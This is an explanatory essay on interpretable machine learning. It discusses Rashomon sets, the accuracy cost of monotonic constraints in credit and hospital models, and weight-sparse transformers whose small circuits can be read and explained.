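Rudin explains the success of simple models by the size of the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For a family of models F and a tolerance ε, the set contains

every model f in F with loss(f) ≤ loss(best model in F) + ε

If the best model misclassifies 14% of patients and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies no more than 15%. Now suppose that F has a million models, of which 500 are short enough for a doctor to grasp. If accuracy had nothing to do with length, the 500 would be as likely as any others to be in the set:

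| Models in the Rashomon set | Short ones expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5% |

Accuracy and length are related, however, so even a huge set of accurate models may contain no short one. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an odd number of twenty switches are on, and all settings are equally common. Countless neural networks with slightly different weights can compute this rule perfectly, but a decision tree that tests fewer than twenty switches on every branch does no better than guessing. A person can state the rule in one sentence, so a comprehensible model exists, but it isn't a small tree. The neural networks all make the same predictions, whereas Rudin's argument requires a large set of models whose predictions differ. Even then, she claims only that the set "probably" contains simpler models.

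An analyst can seldom count the models in the Rashomon set, but she can look for signs that it is large. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests running several standard methods first. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and the harder search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. In the paper's experiments, large sets coincided with similar performance across methods and with accurate simple models. The test can mislead, because several flexible methods may also perform equally well when they have all found the same complicated pattern.

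*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) offers a reason why large sets of good models are common. When an outcome depends heavily on chance or on things nobody recorded, a complex model tends to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts who check their models on held-out cases then tend to choose a simpler family of models, and simpler families contain a larger share of good models. The study measured these shares for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets.

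For sparse decision trees it used TreeFARMS, a program that can list every member of the Rashomon set. An expert with such a list could pick the tree that makes most sense to her rather than accept whichever one an algorithm returned. The two prostate-cancer models that Vallon and colleagues compared offered a similar choice. The choice can matter a great deal to individual patients, because two models that each misclassify 14% of patients may disagree about as many as 28% of them.

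### The price of monotonicity

Researchers can measure how much a constraint reduces performance by training a model with and without it. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, did this for models that predict whether borrowers will default or companies will go bankrupt. He used three popular programs for gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. He constrained an input only if economic reasoning and earlier research both supported the same direction of effect. For example, late payments should never lower the predicted risk.

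His main measure is based on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here reflects how well the model ranks defaulters above borrowers who repaid:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%

He also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). The table gives averages over the three programs.

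| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The individual results for AUC range from a gain of 0.5%, which could be due to chance, to a loss of 2.9%. These percentages slightly understate the losses, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. By Koklev's formula, a fall from 0.80 to 0.78 is a loss of 2.5%, but it removes almost 7% of the model's advantage over guessing.

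For the Polish companies, most of the loss in performance also doesn't show up in AUC. Fewer than 5% of them went bankrupt, and a measure of how well the models identified these companies without false alarms fell by 14% to 16%. The Brier score was also higher, which would matter to a bank that set its interest rates by the predicted probabilities. So a headline range of 0% to 2.9% is too optimistic for anyone who needs more than a ranking.

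Koklev suggests that the cost may depend on how many inputs are constrained relative to the number of cases. His own data don't fit this well. The Polish and German datasets both have one constrained input for every 175 to 180 training cases, yet the average loss of AUC was eight times as large for the Polish one. (The German test set has only 300 borrowers, so its true loss could be considerably higher than 0.3%.)

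Some of the 41 directions may also be wrong for these companies. Koklev retrained one of the programs with every constraint reversed. For Give Me Some Credit, the loss of AUC rose from 0.2% to 21.2%, which is strong evidence that the original directions were right. For the Polish data, the loss was only 1.6 times as large with the reversed constraints as with the original ones. Some financial ratios may be healthiest in the middle of their range, in which case neither direction would suit them.

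In *dnamite*, Van Ness and Udell (2025) present a program for fitting GAMs whose shape functions are small neural networks. They predicted deaths in hospital from the records of 36,639 patients. In one model, they required that predicted risk never fall with age and never rise as patients opened their eyes or spoke more normally. That model's AUC was 0.8484, compared with 0.8521 for their baseline model without constraints.

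Some or all of the 0.0037 difference could be due to five extra terms in the baseline model rather than to the constraints. In the published code, each of these terms combines two inputs, and the constrained model has no such terms. Van Ness and Udell also report a single test split with no margin of error. The example supports their remark that the constraints had little effect, but it isn't enough to determine the size of the effect.

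A larger difference in the same paper had nothing to do with constraints. When the program chose its own inputs from 757 candidates, it kept only 12 and reached an AUC of 0.8792. That gain is seven times the gap between the two other models, and it fits Rudin's view that the choice of inputs often matters more than the type of model. (Van Ness and Udell acknowledge that a user might suspect one of the chosen inputs, a record of how disoriented the patient was, of giving away the outcome.)

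### When a constraint improves predictions

A correct constraint helps when it corrects a chance pattern in the training data. Suppose the true risk of death is 10% in one age group and 12% in the next older group, and a hospital has records of 50 patients from each. By chance, 7 of the younger patients (14%) and 4 of the older ones (8%) died. An unconstrained model that predicts these rates is wrong by four percentage points for each group. A model whose predicted risk can't fall with age will predict the average, 11%, for both groups and be wrong by only one point.

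With 50 patients per group, the younger group will look riskier in about a third of samples. With 5,000 per group, that will happen in less than one in a thousand samples, so the constraint will rarely have any effect. This explains why the doctors' constraints in the prostate-cancer study helped only with the smallest training sets.

Koklev's results give little evidence of improvement. The only gain too large to attribute to chance was a 0.2% better Brier score for one program on the Lending Club data.

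### Networks with few connections

For neural networks, analysts can ask for simpler wiring. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which places each neuron at a point in space and charges for every connection. In essence, it minimises

prediction error + λ × Σ (size of weight × length of connection)

A weight of 2 adds 2λ between neurons one unit apart and 10λ between neurons five units apart. Training therefore removes unnecessary connections and keeps the others short. The method also swaps the positions of neurons if this shortens the wiring. On small tasks, such as calculating formulas, the trained networks split into separate modules that an analyst could see in a drawing.

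Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of a penalty. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, which should reduce the superposition that makes ordinary neurons hard to interpret.

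To measure the effect, they looked at how much of the network each of 20 simple tasks required:

1. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations of some code, for instance whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. A program searches for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. It freezes all other parts at their average activity.
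3. The size of this circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining parts. Gao and colleagues report the geometric mean over the tasks, so that one huge circuit doesn't dominate the result.

Researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one (an ordinary transformer with hardly any zero weights) that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, the model did much worse at that task, so it does rely on the circuit.

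The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies that sign to the end of the string. Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than the size of a circuit, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had seen.

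In a network with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions, so an analyst can avoid some of the loss by using a bigger network. But the method has not yet produced interpretable networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

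The greatest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The comparison of circuits doesn't reflect this because it matches the two models by how well they predict. If it matched them by computation, the sparse model would be much weaker.

The readable circuits also come from a selected set of tasks. Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. They acknowledge that circuit size does not fully capture what people mean by interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead examines whether single weights can be explained. In sparse models, including one from OpenAI, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained, far more than in dense models. This is encouraging, but one weight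 can have different roles in many circuits, so an analyst could explain thousands of weights and still not know what the model will do.

### Why tables don't settle the matter for language models

Rudin's position has good support for tables with meaningful columns, especially when the outcome is as noisy as rearrest or default. The Polish data show that constraints can still substantially reduce performance on such tables. For networks that work on raw text, the existing evidence suggests that making them comprehensible greatly reduces their performance.

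Images fall in between. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical sparrow. She reports that they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. As with a concept bottleneck model, the classification can be explained in terms that people recognise. But a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and an analyst can't see why it rated them as similar.

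The result for tables doesn't carry over to text mainly because people have already chosen useful features for the table. Somebody decided to record the number of prior offences, so a rule can refer to it directly, and a list of three rules can perform about as well as a risk score with 130 factors. A language model receives fragments of words and has to infer from them that one list is inside another, so no short rule about the fragments could perform as well as the model.

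The amount of noise in the data probably also affects how much accuracy a simple model loses. Nobody can predict rearrest very accurately from age and criminal record, so simple and complex models soon reach the same maximum accuracy. Text has far more structure to learn, and larger language models continue to capture more of it. A tolerance that admits a short rule list to the Rashomon set for rearrest may therefore exclude every small model of language.

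A language model also does many more things than a credit model. Even if every ability had a circuit as clear as the one for quotation marks, an analyst spending a day on each would never finish. Gao and colleagues hope automated tools could help, but they acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Gao and colleagues see considerable room to make sparse training more efficient, but they don't expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones. As an alternative, they have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into that of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change through the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether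 a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They propose using bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour of a large model, such as deception. This would not reduce the large model's performance, but it would leave most of its workings unexplained.
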